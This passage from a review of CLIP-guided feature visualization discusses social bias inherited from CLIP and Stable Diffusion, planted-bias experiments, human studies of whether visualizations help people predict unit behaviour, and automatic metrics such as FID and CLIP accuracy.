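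Kazemi and colleagues also found sexual images. They used Stable Diffusion's safety checker, a filter for unsuitable images. It flagged all three attempts to invert "A beautiful landscape", as well as images for "The map of the African continent" and "A scientist conducting groundbreaking research". Many images for the prompt "a successful female student in university" contained underwear or partial nudity.

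The numbers were clearest for celebrity names. The table shows the average number of flagged images out of 100 for five women and four men. OpenCLIP is an open-source version of CLIP. LAION-2B and LAION-400M are public collections of about two billion and 400 million image-text pairs.

| Model | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's CLIP | 66.2 | 14.0 |
| OpenCLIP, trained on LAION-2B | 17.2 | 10.5 |
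| OpenCLIP, trained on LAION-400M | 36.8 | 11.0 |

The rates behind these averages differ greatly between people, but all three models produced more flagged images for the women. The safety checker itself compares CLIP embeddings, so it may have flagged some images wrongly, especially ones as strange as these, but false flags can't explain the visible nudity. The rates for women also vary greatly with the training data, which suggests that better filtering of that data would help.

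Kazemi and colleagues point out that such behaviour may not appear when CLIP is used for other purposes, such as classifying photographs. But CLIP-Illusion uses CLIP in almost exactly the way they did, so this caveat offers little reassurance here.

### Newer encoders and image generators

More recent studies find the same kind of bias in CLIP-type encoders. *Vision-Language Models display a strong gender bias* (2025) reports consistent gender bias in every model tested, slightly stronger in transformers than in convolutional networks. *Surgeons Are Indian Males and Speech Therapists Are White Females* (2025) examines two of OpenAI's CLIP models and two larger OpenCLIP models, using prompts that mention no gender, age or race, such as "Photo of a dentist". The associations it reports include surgeons with Indian men and speech therapists with white women.

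Much of this bias comes from the training data. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) used automatic tools to find people across the dataset and label their perceived gender and ethnicity. They counted how often men and women appeared in images whose texts contained particular terms. A straight-line fit to these counts predicted 60 to 70 per cent of the gender bias in CLIP and Stable Diffusion models trained on the dataset. They also found that men, and people perceived as Black or Middle Eastern, appeared with crime-related content more often than expected.

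*Newer Is Not Fairer* (Gupta and Brown, 2026) compared four versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, using 8,000 images generated from 20 occupations and five gender-neutral wordings, such as "a photo of a" and "a headshot of a". Face-analysis software classified the people in the images, and it agreed with a human reviewer on gender in 48 of 50 images. The last column shows how much the share of men typically varies, in percentage points, when only the wording changes.

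| Version | Men | White people | Variation with wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 77.0% | 56.7% | 9.6 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 77.3% | 57.1% | 12.0 |
| SDXL | 81.0% | 60.7% | 12.0 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 70.1% | 62.0% | 13.3 |

Women make up 48 per cent of scientists in the United States but only 1 to 18 per cent of the generated scientists. They make up 82 per cent of social workers but 22 per cent of those generated by version 2.1. The newest version was better on average but worse for pilots, and 98 per cent of the pilots it generated were men. Gupta and Brown generated all images at 512 by 512 pixels, half the width SDXL was designed for, which may have contributed to SDXL's poor result.

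Other recent generators are biased too. *BAFIS* (Klassert, Ulges and Fu, 2026) found systematic gender and ethnicity bias in five models, including Midjourney v6.1, DALL-E 3 and FLUX.1-dev. Using a newer generator will therefore not remove the problem from feature visualization. The row for version 1.5 is the most relevant at present because the methods that send gradients through a generator mostly use old versions, such as version 1.4 in DEXTER.

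### Looking for bias with a biased guide

The most difficult case is a search for social bias in a classifier, because the guide and the classifier may be biased in the same respect. A short calculation shows what can go wrong. Suppose that a generator draws men in a share g of its images, and that the classifier assigns a share p_m of the men and a share p_w of the women to the class in question. Someone who looks only at the accepted images, as DEXTER's captioning model does, sees a share m of men, where

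m / (1 − m) = [g / (1 − g)] · [p_m / p_w]

The first factor belongs to the generator and the second to the classifier. The viewer sees only their product. With g = 0.77, as in Stable Diffusion 1.5, three invented classifiers would give these results:

| Classifier | Men accepted | Women accepted | Men among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats both alike | 60% | 60% | 77% |
| Favours women | 20% | 67% | 50% |
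| Favours men | 60% | 20% | 91% |

The guide makes the first classifier look biased when it isn't. The second is strongly biased, but its accepted images look balanced because the guide's bias cancels the classifier's. Only the third classifier's images correctly indicate whether it is biased, and even they don't show how much of the excess comes from the classifier.

A guide can also hide a bias by never generating the content that would reveal it. Pennisi and colleagues suspected this of the older generator that kept producing bees. The same could happen with people. If a generator produces hardly any images of women as pilots, the accepted images can't show how the classifier responds to women pilots.

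The calculation assumes a fixed prompt, whereas most of these methods optimize the prompt or other inputs of the generator. Optimization can overcome a generator's default if the change raises the classifier's score enough, but it can also exaggerate a small bias, as in the inversions of CLIP.

DEXTER's written report on the class "volleyball" mentioned young women playing and mixed-gender teams. When Carnemolla and colleagues added these phrases to the prompt, the share of images the classifier labelled correctly rose from 66 to 78 per cent. This could mean that the classifier associates volleyball with women. It could equally mean that the classifier needs players in the image, since the plain prompt may produce a ball lying on its own. Testing the same prompt with young men would help to decide between these explanations, but the paper doesn't include that test.

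### Two experiments with planted bias

Researchers can test whether a method detects a social bias by training a classifier on deliberately skewed data. DiffExplainer and DEXTER were both tested this way with FairFaces, a collection of more than 100,000 photographs of faces balanced across seven demographic groups.

Pennisi and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 to estimate people's age, and paired each age range with one ethnicity:

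| Age range | Planted ethnicity |
|---|---|
| 10–19 | Black |
| 20–29 | East Asian |
| 30–39 | Latino or Hispanic |
| 40–49 | Middle Eastern |
| 50–59 | Southeast Asian |
| 60–69 | White |

DiffExplainer's pictures reportedly showed the planted ethnicities clearly, along with age-related details. The experiment has no classifier trained on balanced data for comparison, but the six classes partly serve as controls for one another. The same generator drew all of them, and its usual tendency to draw white faces can't explain why the five other ethnicities appeared in the classes where they were planted. The white faces for the oldest group are much weaker evidence, because the generator might have produced them anyway.

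The researchers judged the pictures by eye, however, and knew what they were looking for. The test was also easy. When ethnicity correlates this closely with age, a classifier can almost ignore age, which gives the optimization a strong signal. The result doesn't show whether DiffExplainer would detect a moderate bias, or how often it would suggest an ethnic bias in a classifier without one.

The two age classifiers in *DEXTER*, described earlier, can also be used to check for false findings, because one was trained on gender-balanced data. A notable gender imbalance appeared only in the reports on the other classifier, whose training data had too many men in their twenties and too many women in their fifties.

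This is the stronger design because both classifiers are examined with the same generator and language models. In the formula above, dividing the odds for one classifier by the odds for the other removes the generator's factor:

[m₁ / (1 − m₁)] / [m₂ / (1 − m₂)] = (p_m / p_w)₁ / (p_m / p_w)₂

In the invented table, the odds of seeing a man are about 10 to 1 for the classifier that favours men and 3.35 to 1 for the fair one. The ratio of these odds is 3, the same as the first classifier's preference for men (60 against 20 per cent).

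The cancellation is exact only if the prompt is the same for both classifiers, but DEXTER optimizes a separate prompt for each. If one classifier responds to military uniforms, the search may settle on the word "soldier", for which the generator produces mostly images of men. The difference between the reports would still come from the classifiers, but a reader would wrongly attribute it to gender.

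For the older group, the report on the skewed classifier described the people in the images as too young. This fits the planted bias, since a classifier that relies on gender could accept a young woman as someone in her fifties. Stable Diffusion may also tend to generate young women, but the report on the balanced classifier did not mention people looking too young.

Both reports on the skewed classifier also alleged a skin-tone bias that nobody had planted. The language model that wrote the captions was told to describe each person's ethnicity and age, and the one that wrote the reports had to say whether the class was biased. These instructions explain why skin tone came up at all, but not why the reports alleged this bias only in the skewed classifier, because the instructions were the same for both classifiers. The training images may have differed in ethnicity by accident, or the 50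 captions behind each report may have varied by chance. Training several classifiers on each kind of data and generating several reports for each would show how often such allegations appear without cause.

Outside an experiment, an auditor usually has only one classifier and no balanced version to compare it with. The nearest substitute is to run the same generator with prompts that don't depend on the classifier, then measure the fractions of generated men and women that the classifier accepts, p_m and p_w. Because each group is measured separately, the generator's tendency to draw men more often doesn't affect the result, provided that it draws both groups equally well.

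### Features that no common phrase names

All the errors so far involve content that has a name, but a unit may also respond to something that people have no short description for. *NeuroInspect* identified three units in a flower classifier that seemed to respond to particular flower shapes, and notes that such fine distinctions are difficult to express as labels. Augustin and colleagues make a similar point about groups of images on which a classifier fails. These groups may not appear in any dataset, and there may be no prompt that describes them precisely enough for a generator to draw them.

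CLIP guidance can hide the specific detail a unit responds to. CLIP learns from captioned images, so it probably learns little about visual differences that captions never mention. If a unit responds to a certain curl of the petals, drawing that curl correctly doesn't raise CLIP's similarity score, but adding features typical of the flower in the prompt does. The image may then show an ordinary tulip with the curl barely visible, and a viewer would probably call the unit a tulip detector.

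This problem affects some methods more than others. DiffExplainer, DiG-IN and DEXTER all depend on a generator that learned from captioned images, and DEXTER is also limited to real words. CLIP-Illusion changes the pixels directly, so the unit's gradient can still produce a shape that has no name.

A word search can also mislead an audit for social bias. Suppose most photographs of older people in a training set came from one camera with a slight blur, and the classifier learned to rely on the blur. A word search might return "grandmother" or "portrait", and an auditor would then look for a problem with gender or pose instead of the blur.

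### Which remedies help

*NeuroInspect* proposes removing the face from the trumpet picture by masking the regions where the unit is inactive. This works because the face is separate from the trumpet. But masking can't remove a social bias from a picture for a unit that responds to faces, because no mask can separate a face from its apparent gender or skin tone.

A weaker guide reduces every kind of content inherited from the guiding model, but it also makes pictures harder to read. Rewording the prompt is a better fix for an ambiguous word because it avoids this drawback. The prompt "a trumpet, a brass instrument" would almost certainly keep Trump out of the picture. Similarly, a longer description such as "the space bar of a computer keyboard" should help with compounds. Averaging over many sentence templates, as CLIP-Illusion does, doesn't solve either problem, since every template contains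 the same name.

Rewording is less reliable for social bias. Gupta and Brown found that even neutral changes of wording can shift the share of men considerably, and more so in newer generators. Naming the gender worked almost perfectly in the inversions of CLIP. However, *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) describes an earlier audit of image generators in which prompts that explicitly contradicted a stereotype had limited effect. The most useful approach is probably to make matched pictures, for example of a male and a female nurse, check that they match the prompts, and compare how strongly the unit responds to each. This lets the researcher control gender instead of leaving it to the guiding model.

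The natural remedy for unfamiliar domains is an encoder trained on images and texts from the right field. Training one requires many captioned images from that field, and *NeuroInspect* doesn't test such an encoder on the Lego bricks. A specialized encoder would also have its own associations. If the captions in a collection of medical images mention a disease mostly for patients of one sex, the encoder will probably link the disease to that sex.

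Using several guides together helps against errors that only one of them makes, such as the flagged images of celebrities, whose number varied greatly between CLIP models. But the gender bias appeared in all the encoders that researchers tested. The results of Girrbach and colleagues suggest this is because models trained on similar images from the internet learn similar associations. If three guides all produce images of male mechanics, that is therefore hardly better evidence about the classifier than if one does.

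Safety filters are meant to remove sexual and violent images, which is sensible when the public will see the results. *DEXTER* uses Stable Diffusion's built-in checker to do this. But a filter can create a new bias if it removes one group more often than another. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* cites work on ChatGPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash which found stricter moderation of sexual and female-specific content than of violent or male-specific content. If a generator drew equal numbers of men and women, and a filter discarded 10 per cent of the men and 40 per cent of the women, men would make up 60 per cent of the remaining images. A filter can also hide a real finding, such as a classifier's reliance on bare skin to recognize a bathing cap. Researchers could guard against both problems by recording the prompts, how many images the filter removed, and how strongly those images activated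 the unit.

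## Testing whether the images help people understand a unit

People can still learn little about a unit from a guided picture that avoids all of these errors. To find out whether the picture helps, researchers have to test it with people. They have used four different measures, each with its own weakness.

| Measure | What participants do | How a picture can score well without explaining the unit |
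|---|---|---|
| Preference | Choose the picture they find easiest to understand | It clearly shows a familiar object |
| Resemblance | Compare the picture with highlighted parts of photographs | It shows the same scene, or the highlighting is wrong |
| Prediction | Say which of two new images excites the unit more | Participants guess well from the new images alone |
| Description | Put into words what the unit responds to | It suggests the same wrong answer to everyone |

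Testing whether people can predict a unit's responses comes closest to measuring what they want from an explanation, because someone who understands a unit should be able to say how it will respond to a new input. The published studies of CLIP-guided pictures mainly measured preference and resemblance instead.

### Which picture people find easiest to understand

The survey in *NeuroInspect* compared unguided visualizations, pictures optimized to increase both the unit's activation and the class score, and full CLIP-Illusion pictures, which are also optimized for similarity to the class name. The researchers chose 20 ImageNet classes at random and made pictures for the units with the largest weights for each class in a ResNet-18. Participants read that the images visualized "one of the features related to class" followed by the class name, and then chose a visualization that they found easy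 to understand. The participants were 20 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers and eight computer vision practitioners.

| Picture | Chosen by lay raters | Chosen by practitioners |
|---|---|---|
| Unguided | 17.42% | 3.75% |
| Unit and class score, without CLIP | 39.89% | 16.25% |
| CLIP-Illusion | 42.70% | 80.0% |

For the lay raters, nearly all of the improvement came from the class score. CLIP added 2.8 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. Even if all 20 people had judged all 20 classes independently, the standard error of that difference would be about 4.5 points. The practitioners' preference for CLIP-Illusion is much too strong to be due to chance, but it comes from only eight people. It's unclear why the two groups differed. Practitioners may care more about seeing a coherent object, or they may have recognized which pictures came from the new method.

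The question also favours CLIP-Illusion, because participants read the same class name that the CLIP term steers the picture towards. For the round-hole unit, for example, CLIP makes the holes look like part of a saltshaker, so someone who has just read "saltshaker" sees the connection immediately. An unguided picture of the unit might show the holes just as faithfully, but it doesn't depend on the class, so it doesn't show how the holes relate to saltshakers.

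A picture that CLIP produced for "saltshaker" without using any unit would probably have done very well in this survey. Offering it as a fourth option would have shown how much the unit affected raters' choices, and leaving out the class name would have removed CLIP guidance's advantage. Given that advantage, the near tie among lay raters is a disappointing result for CLIP guidance.

Görgün and colleagues had the same problem when they tested VITAL, which matches the activations of real photographs and does not use CLIP. In one task, 58 volunteers read the names of ten classes and rated from 1 to 5 how well each picture reflected its class. VITAL received many more ratings of 4 and 5 than the competing methods. The researchers point out that the class name tells volunteers what the picture should show, so they added two tasks that don't mention it.

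### Resemblance to a highlighted part of a photograph

Pennisi and colleagues asked 100 master's and doctoral students in computer science to compare synthetic pictures with real photographs in which a soft mask highlighted certain parts. The students rated the resemblance from 1 (none) to 5 (strong). DiffExplainer's pictures averaged 3.08, while those made by feature attack, the pixel-based method behind Salient ImageNet, averaged 2.40.

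The difference is statistically significant (t = 10.32), but 3.08 is only just above the middle of the scale. Feature attack is also a weak baseline, since its pictures consist largely of artificial patterns. A comparison with MACO, or with a second set of top-activating photographs, would have been a harder test.

The masks are an awkward standard for this study because Pennisi and colleagues blamed similar heat maps for DiffExplainer's disagreements with Salient ImageNet. If a mask covers both a marmot and the rock under it, a picture of either will seem to match, even if the unit responds to only one of them.

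The same students also recorded what appeared in the pictures for each class's five most important units. The pictures mostly showed context for classes that Salient ImageNet treats as biased, and most often showed the whole object for unbiased classes. This supports using DiffExplainer to spot biased classes, but it doesn't show whether the picture for any single unit is right.

In the *DEXTER* study, 100 Mechanical Turk participants compared pictures from DEXTER and DiffExplainer with heat maps from Salient ImageNet. They labelled the similarity rather than scoring it, choosing "perceptual" for a shared shape, texture or colour, "conceptual" for a shared meaning or context, or "none". They also justified each answer in writing. Each unit received between ten and eleven responses per method on average.

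DEXTER's pictures did better on conceptual similarity, and DiffExplainer's did better on perceptual similarity. People answered "none" less often for DEXTER. The overall difference was significant (p = 0.032). This pattern fits DEXTER's restriction to real words, which mostly name things and places.

However, conceptual similarity isn't necessarily the better kind. If a unit responds to coarse fur, a picture with the right texture explains it well even if the animal is wrong. Conceptual similarity can also come from the guide. When a heat map highlights the snow around a dog sled, Stable Diffusion's default picture of a dog sled will probably show snow too. Fewer people saw no similarity at all, which is better evidence for DEXTER, though this could also be partly because its pictures contain more things.

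In VITAL's second task, the 58 volunteers saw crops of photographs that strongly excited a hidden unit and rated how well each synthetic picture matched them. They rated VITAL's pictures clearly higher than MACO's. But VITAL constructs its pictures from the activation statistics of the same kind of crops, so a high rating mainly confirms that the method achieves the resemblance it was designed for.

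### Predicting which photograph excites the unit

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested whether people could use visualizations to predict the responses of channels inside GoogLeNet. Participants saw reference images that excited a channel strongly and others that excited it weakly. They then chose which of two new photographs they thought would excite the channel strongly. The new photographs came from the two ends of the activation range, which made the task as easy as possible.

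Ten people took part in the main comparison. They chose correctly in 82 per cent of trials with synthetic references made by the standard recipe, 92 per cent with real photographs, and close to 50 per cent, the rate expected from guessing, with no references. They were also more confident with photographs and gave correct answers about 3.7 seconds sooner.

So unguided visualizations help people, but photographs help more. Borowski and colleagues had included the photographs only as a simple baseline. In a second experiment with 23 people, experts did no better than lay participants, and choosing channels known for clear visualizations made no significant difference. When participants saw only one strongly exciting image, accuracy was 65 per cent with a synthetic image and 73 per cent with a photograph.

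Photographs have an advantage in this test because the new images are also photographs. A participant can match fur to fur without working out what a strange synthetic texture represents. CLIP-guided images might reduce this advantage because they look more natural, but they could also mislead participants into matching the new photographs to an object that CLIP added.

### Correct answers without understanding

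Six years later, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found a flaw in this kind of test. Participants can use the weakly exciting references to answer by elimination. In one example, these references make it obvious that the unit isn't a corn detector, so participants can rule out one of the two new photographs without knowing what the unit does respond to.

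To measure the effect, Colin and colleagues took trials for two networks from a large 2023 comparison by Roland Zimmermann, Thomas Klein and Wieland Brendel. They replaced the reference images that strongly excite the unit with images from the middle of the activation ranking (number 25,000 out of 50,000), which show almost nothing about the unit. If the test measured only understanding, participants who saw these images should have been right half the time.

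| Network | Participants | Trials | Correct with uninformative references | Correct in the original study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 62 | 2,480 | 60.0% | 83% |
| ViT-B/32 | 46 | 1,840 | 53.6% | 80% |

Both results are significantly above 50 per cent. Elimination helped more with one network than with the other, so scores for different networks are not directly comparable. Colin and colleagues subtract each network's new baseline from its original score and conclude that the transformer (ViT-B/32) is easier to interpret than the ResNet-50, which reverses the original ranking.

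That reversal is less certain than the flaw itself, because it depends on how one corrects for the baseline. Suppose participants understand a share k of the trials and answer those correctly, and on the rest they succeed at the baseline rate b. Their accuracy is then

accuracy = k + (1 − k)·b, so k = (accuracy − b) / (1 − b)

This gives k = 0.23/0.40, or 57.5 per cent, for the ResNet-50 and k = 0.264/0.464, or 56.9 per cent, for the transformer. The two networks score almost the same after this common correction for guessing.

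The main experiment by Borowski and colleagues also used weakly exciting references, so participants may have scored higher by elimination, perhaps especially with photographs, where it is easy to recognize what to rule out. But when participants saw only a single strongly exciting image, they still scored eight points higher with photographs. The flaw therefore doesn't overturn the finding that photographs help more than unguided visualizations.

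### Predicting the effect of covering part of an image

In theory, synthetic images separate what excites a unit, such as a lawn mower, from what merely appears beside it, such as grass. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested whether people benefit from this.

Participants saw two copies of a photograph that strongly excited a GoogLeNet unit, each with a uniformly coloured square of 90 by 90 pixels covering part of it. The square was placed where it reduced the activation most in one copy, and where it left the activation as high as possible in the other. Participants had to pick the copy that excited the unit more. Someone who knows that a unit responds to dogs' eyes, for instance, should reject the copy in which the square hides the eyes.

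The researchers tested five conditions, with 50 crowdsourced participants in each. One group saw no references. The others saw nine strongly exciting images of one type:

- unguided visualizations
- photographs
- a mixture of five photographs and four visualizations
- photographs in which everything was blurred except the most important patch

No group saw weakly exciting references, so the kind of elimination that Colin and colleagues describe wasn't possible.

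Participants were right in 60 per cent of trials without references, 67 or 68 per cent with visualizations (the paper gives both figures), and 66 to 67 per cent with the other three types of reference. Visualizations gave people some useful information, but no more than photographs did. Combining the two worked no better than using either alone, although researchers often recommend looking at both. Two of the study's researchers took the whole test and also did about equally well with every type of reference.

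People reached 60 per cent without references by guessing from the two copies alone. Many units respond to parts of objects, so covering the main object usually lowers the activation more than covering the sky. Zimmermann and colleagues defined several simple guessing strategies for comparison, such as always choosing the copy whose square is further from the centre.

Guessing was an even bigger problem for Fel and colleagues when they used the same task to test MACO. In a pilot study with 42 people, participants who saw no visualizations were right 83 per cent of the time, because one of the two squares often covered only background. The researchers therefore moved that square onto a different object or another part of the same object.

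The main study had 191 participants, but the analysis excluded 17 who scored significantly below chance, leaving 174. Each participant completed 57 trials, covering 19 class outputs in each of three networks. One group saw pictures made by the standard method, a control group saw none, and two groups saw MACO pictures, one with and one without a mask that hides regions the optimization barely changed.

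Both MACO groups did better than the control group. Their odds of a correct answer were about 2.5 times as high without the mask and twice as high with it. If the control group had been right 60 per cent of the time, for example, the MACO groups would have been right about 79 and 75 per cent of the time. MACO also did better than the standard recipe, which did not differ significantly from the control.

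The standard recipe still seems to help a little. The reported differences imply that its odds of success were about 1.3 times those of the control group, which would raise a success rate of 60 per cent to about 66. That is close to the gain Zimmermann and colleagues measured, so the two studies may agree better than their conclusions suggest.

MACO's result is the best evidence that a more readable visualization can improve people's predictions. But the study had no group that saw photographs, so it doesn't show whether MACO overcomes the advantage photographs have over visualizations. It also tested only class outputs, such as "peacock", "llama" and "broccoli". A participant who recognizes a peacock in the visualization can infer that covering the peacock in a photograph will lower the activation, and the word "peacock" might have helped just as much. For hidden units, which have no names,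 the benefit could be much smaller.

Görgün and colleagues followed the same protocol with 42 people and a ResNet-50. For four class outputs, participants were right in 100 per cent of trials with VITAL (42 of 42), 92.9 per cent with MACO (39 of 42) and 90.5 per cent with the standard recipe (38 of 42), so VITAL's lead over MACO was three answers. For nine hidden units, the scores were 95.2, 88.9 and 87.3 per cent, in the same order.

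Scores this close to the maximum leave little room to show differences between methods. The 83 per cent in MACO's pilot also suggests that participants might have done well without any pictures. The researchers don't mention a control group that could rule this out.

### Putting a unit into words

In VITAL's third task, the volunteers described a synthetic picture in a word or short phrase, without being given a class name. Each participant saw only one method's picture for each class. A language model then measured how close each answer was to the class name. VITAL's median similarity was more than 0.2 higher than those of MACO and DeepInversion, another method that optimizes pixels.

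This is a good test of whether people can recognize the class, but it relies on the class name being the correct description of the unit. For example, VITAL's picture of an agaric without a stem may be more faithful to the unit but harder to name, in which case it would score worse.

The second part of the study in *DEXTER* tested written reports on classifiers with and without a planted gender bias. Participants first learned whether the training data contained such a bias, then rated from 1 to 5 how accurately the report reflected this. The average ratings were 4.20 and 4.10 for the two reports on the biased classifier, and 3.89 and 3.88 for those on the balanced one.

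These ratings show that people who know the answer can find it in the report, but an auditor doesn't know the answer and has to decide which of the report's claims to believe. Someone looking for gender bias may also pay little attention to other claims, such as the one about the skin-tone bias that nobody had planted. A more realistic test would give people the report and then ask them which biases the classifier has.

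### Pointing, describing and feeling sure

Colin and colleagues replaced the choice between two images with two tasks that have no wrong option to eliminate. They tested features from sparse autoencoders in six vision transformers. Two of these, ViT-S and ViT-B, were trained on labelled images. The other four, DINOv2, DINOv3, CLIP and SigLIP, were foundation models, which learn from large collections without such labels. CLIP was therefore one of the networks being studied and was not used to guide the making of images.

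For every feature, participants saw a MACO image together with nine photographs that strongly excited the feature and a heat map for each photograph showing where the feature responded. In the pointing task, they clicked on the place in a new photograph where they expected the feature to respond. In the describing task, they wrote a short description of the feature and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

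The researchers recruited about 440 people and analysed some 13,400 responses from the 377 who passed the quality checks. To pass, participants had to solve at least four of six practice trials, answer all four attention checks correctly and finish in a plausible time.

To score a click, the software looks up the heat at that point in the new photograph. Let p be the share of pixels with less heat than the clicked one, and p_μ the share with less than the average heat. The score is

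s = 0.5·p/p_μ if p < p_μ, and s = 0.5 + 0.5·(p − p_μ)/(1 − p_μ) otherwise

A click on a spot with exactly average heat scores 0.5, and a click on the hottest spot scores 1. The researchers treat 0.5 as chance level, which is only approximately right. A random click scores 0.75 − 0.5·p_μ on average, where p_μ is the fraction of pixels with below-average heat. This equals 0.5 only when p_μ is 0.5. For a feature with one small hot spot, p_μ might be 0.8, and random clicks would then score 0.35 on average.

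The describing task has no correct answer, so the researchers used two substitute measures. One is agreement, the average similarity between different people's descriptions of the same feature. The other is plausibility, the CLIP similarity between a description and crops of the nine photographs. The table gives the pointing scores multiplied by 100.

| Network | Pointing | Agreement | Confidence |
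|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | 86.0 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

All four foundation models scored below ViT-B, the labelled network of the same size, on pointing, agreement and plausibility. Features that respond in a small area were easier to understand than diffuse ones. Across the six networks, the rank correlation between how concentrated the features were and the pointing score was 0.91. The imperfect chance level can't explain this correlation, because random clicks score lower on concentrated features.

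A poor score can result from the unit rather than the feature visualization. Participants had the same kinds of explanation for every network, but pointing scores ranged from 71 to 86. Researchers can therefore compare two visualization methods only if they test them on the same units.

People's confidence was a poor indicator of how well they understood a feature, with a correlation of only 0.34 with plausibility and 0.30 with agreement. People were most confident about DINOv2's features, but those features had the lowest scores for pointing and agreement. Colin and colleagues also show examples of features that people described confidently but inaccurately.

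CLIP-guided pictures usually show clear, familiar objects, so they could easily make people more confident about what a unit does without making them more accurate. Such pictures would still do well in a preference survey, because participants choose the picture that seems clear to them.

The study can't show how much the MACO images contributed, since everyone also saw photographs and heat maps. The heat maps alone may have been enough for many pointing trials. People may also click on the main object by habit, as they seem to do when they guess in the occlusion task. Comparing groups that saw only the MACO image, only the photographs and heat maps, or nothing would help separate these effects.

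### A prediction test for CLIP-guided pictures

Participants in the CLIP-Illusion, DiffExplainer and DEXTER studies chose pictures, judged resemblance or rated reports. They did not have to predict how a unit would respond to a new image. An experiment on this could take most of its design from existing prediction tests, but it would need some additional control groups because a vision-language model guides the visualizations.

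Each participant would see one type of reference for a random selection of hidden units, and then choose which of two new photographs excites the unit more:

| References | What a comparison with guided pictures would show |
|---|---|
| Pictures from the same guide and text, without the unit | Whether the unit's influence on the picture helps |
| The text alone | Whether the picture is more useful than the words |
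| Unguided pictures of the unit | Whether the guide helps |
| Top-activating photographs | Whether synthesis is worth the effort |
| No references | How far guessing goes |

Pictures made without the unit are the most important control. Suppose people were right 75 per cent of the time with CLIP-Illusion pictures and 74 per cent with pictures that CLIP had made from the class name alone. Almost all of the benefit of the guided pictures would then come from the name, and a test without this control would not show that.

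The two new photographs in each trial should show the same class, so that recognizing the class doesn't reveal the answer. For the unit that seems to respond to round holes, both could show saltshakers, one with its holes facing the camera and the other seen from the side. Trials should not include weakly exciting references. Some pairs should come from the middle of the activation range, since a unit's usual behaviour isn't limited to extremes.

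Some trials should also ask participants to choose between an image that matches what CLIP added and one that activates the unit. If CLIP adds water to the visualization of a unit that responds only to a bird's beak, participants may wrongly predict that a photograph of a lake will activate the unit more than a close-up of a beak. With enough such trials, the experiment could detect visualizations that make people's predictions worse than having no visualization.

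Smaller effects take more participants to detect. For the usual 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 60 to 67 per cent, a study needs about 740 independent answers per group. Each group in the study by Zimmermann and colleagues gave 900. Detecting a rise from 67 to 70 per cent would take nearly 3,800 per group, so that study could easily have missed a small advantage of visualizations over photographs. Answers from the same person or about the same unit aren't fully independent, which raises the required numbers.

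Participants should also rate their confidence in each answer. Guided pictures would do more harm than noisy ones, which make people hesitate, if they left accuracy unchanged but made people more confident in their wrong answers.

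## Automatic scores, and judging with the model that did the guiding

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so papers on feature visualization compare methods mostly by automatic scores. The five common ones are the unit's activation, the target network's accuracy on the images, FID, classification by CLIP, and CLIP-IQA, which uses CLIP to rate image quality. A method can improve any of these scores without explaining the unit better.

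### Activation and accuracy

A high activation shows that a picture excites the unit, but not which part of the picture does so. The activation also depends on how researchers present the picture to the network. Görgün and colleagues made pictures for 90 hidden units of a ResNet-50 and compared them with the 50 photographs that excited each unit most. VITAL's pictures produced the higher activation in 56 per cent of the comparisons, those of the standard Fourier recipe in 31 per cent and MACO's in 26 per cent. The figures for the Fourier recipe and MACO are oddly low, since both methods maximize activation. A likely reason is that both raise the average activation over random crops, while the comparison seems to use the whole picture.

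Accuracy is the share of class pictures that the target network assigns to the intended class. It can be surprisingly low for the same reason. The ResNet-50 gave MACO's tiger 58 per cent probability for "tiger" and 16 per cent for "apiary", and it classified MACO's Maltese dog as a silky terrier, with "coral reef" in second place. Görgün and colleagues also tried MACO at a width of 1,024 pixels instead of 224 and found the larger pictures easier to read, but accuracy fell from 29.4 to 2.1 per cent.

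High accuracy is not a reliable sign of a good explanation either. DeepInversion reached 100 per cent on the ResNet-50, but it optimizes the class score directly. In the table, CLIP's top-1 score is the share of pictures for which it ranks the intended class first, and its top-5 score is the share for which it ranks that class among the first five.

| Images | ResNet-50 accuracy | FID | CLIP top-1 | CLIP top-5 |
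|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | – | – | 69.11% | 92.23% |
| VITAL | 99.90% | 58.79 | 66.62% | 92.56% |
| DeepInversion, 64 images at a time | 100.00% | 35.76 | 29.90% | 55.20% |
| DeepInversion, one image at a time | 100.00% | 123.77 | 4.73% | 12.63% |
| MACO | 29.43% | 360.74 | 12.87% | 29.73% |
| Fourier recipe | 21.30% | 422.44 | 6.73% | 18.27% |

When DeepInversion generated one image at a time, the ResNet-50 that guided it classified every image as the intended class, but CLIP did so for fewer than one in twenty. Perfect accuracy on the guiding network therefore shows only that the optimization worked on that network.

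### Distance from real photographs

FID, the measure of realism from the comparison of CLIP inversions, starts with a network that converts every synthetic and real image into a list of features. The software then computes the mean m and the covariance matrix C for each of the two groups:

FID = ‖m₁ − m₂‖² + Tr(C₁ + C₂ − 2(C₁C₂)^{1/2})

The first term is large when the average features differ, and the second when the features vary in different ways. The formula doesn't include the unit being visualized, so randomly selected photographs would get an excellent FID even though they explain nothing about that unit.

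The network used to compute FID can change which method scores better. For a DenseNet121, Görgün and colleagues found that VITAL had a better FID than DeepInversion with ResNet-50 features (79.40 against 93.26), but a worse one with the DenseNet's own features (0.27 against 0.20). Both methods match feature statistics of the network they explain, so an FID computed with that network's features partly measures what they already optimize. Görgün and colleagues acknowledge that FID is aligned with VITAL's objective.

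FID can also improve while CLIP's accuracy falls. When VITAL used 5 reference photographs per class instead of 50, its FID improved from 58.79 to 40.30, but CLIP's top-1 accuracy dropped from 66.62 to 57.60 per cent.

### Two ways to use CLIP as a judge

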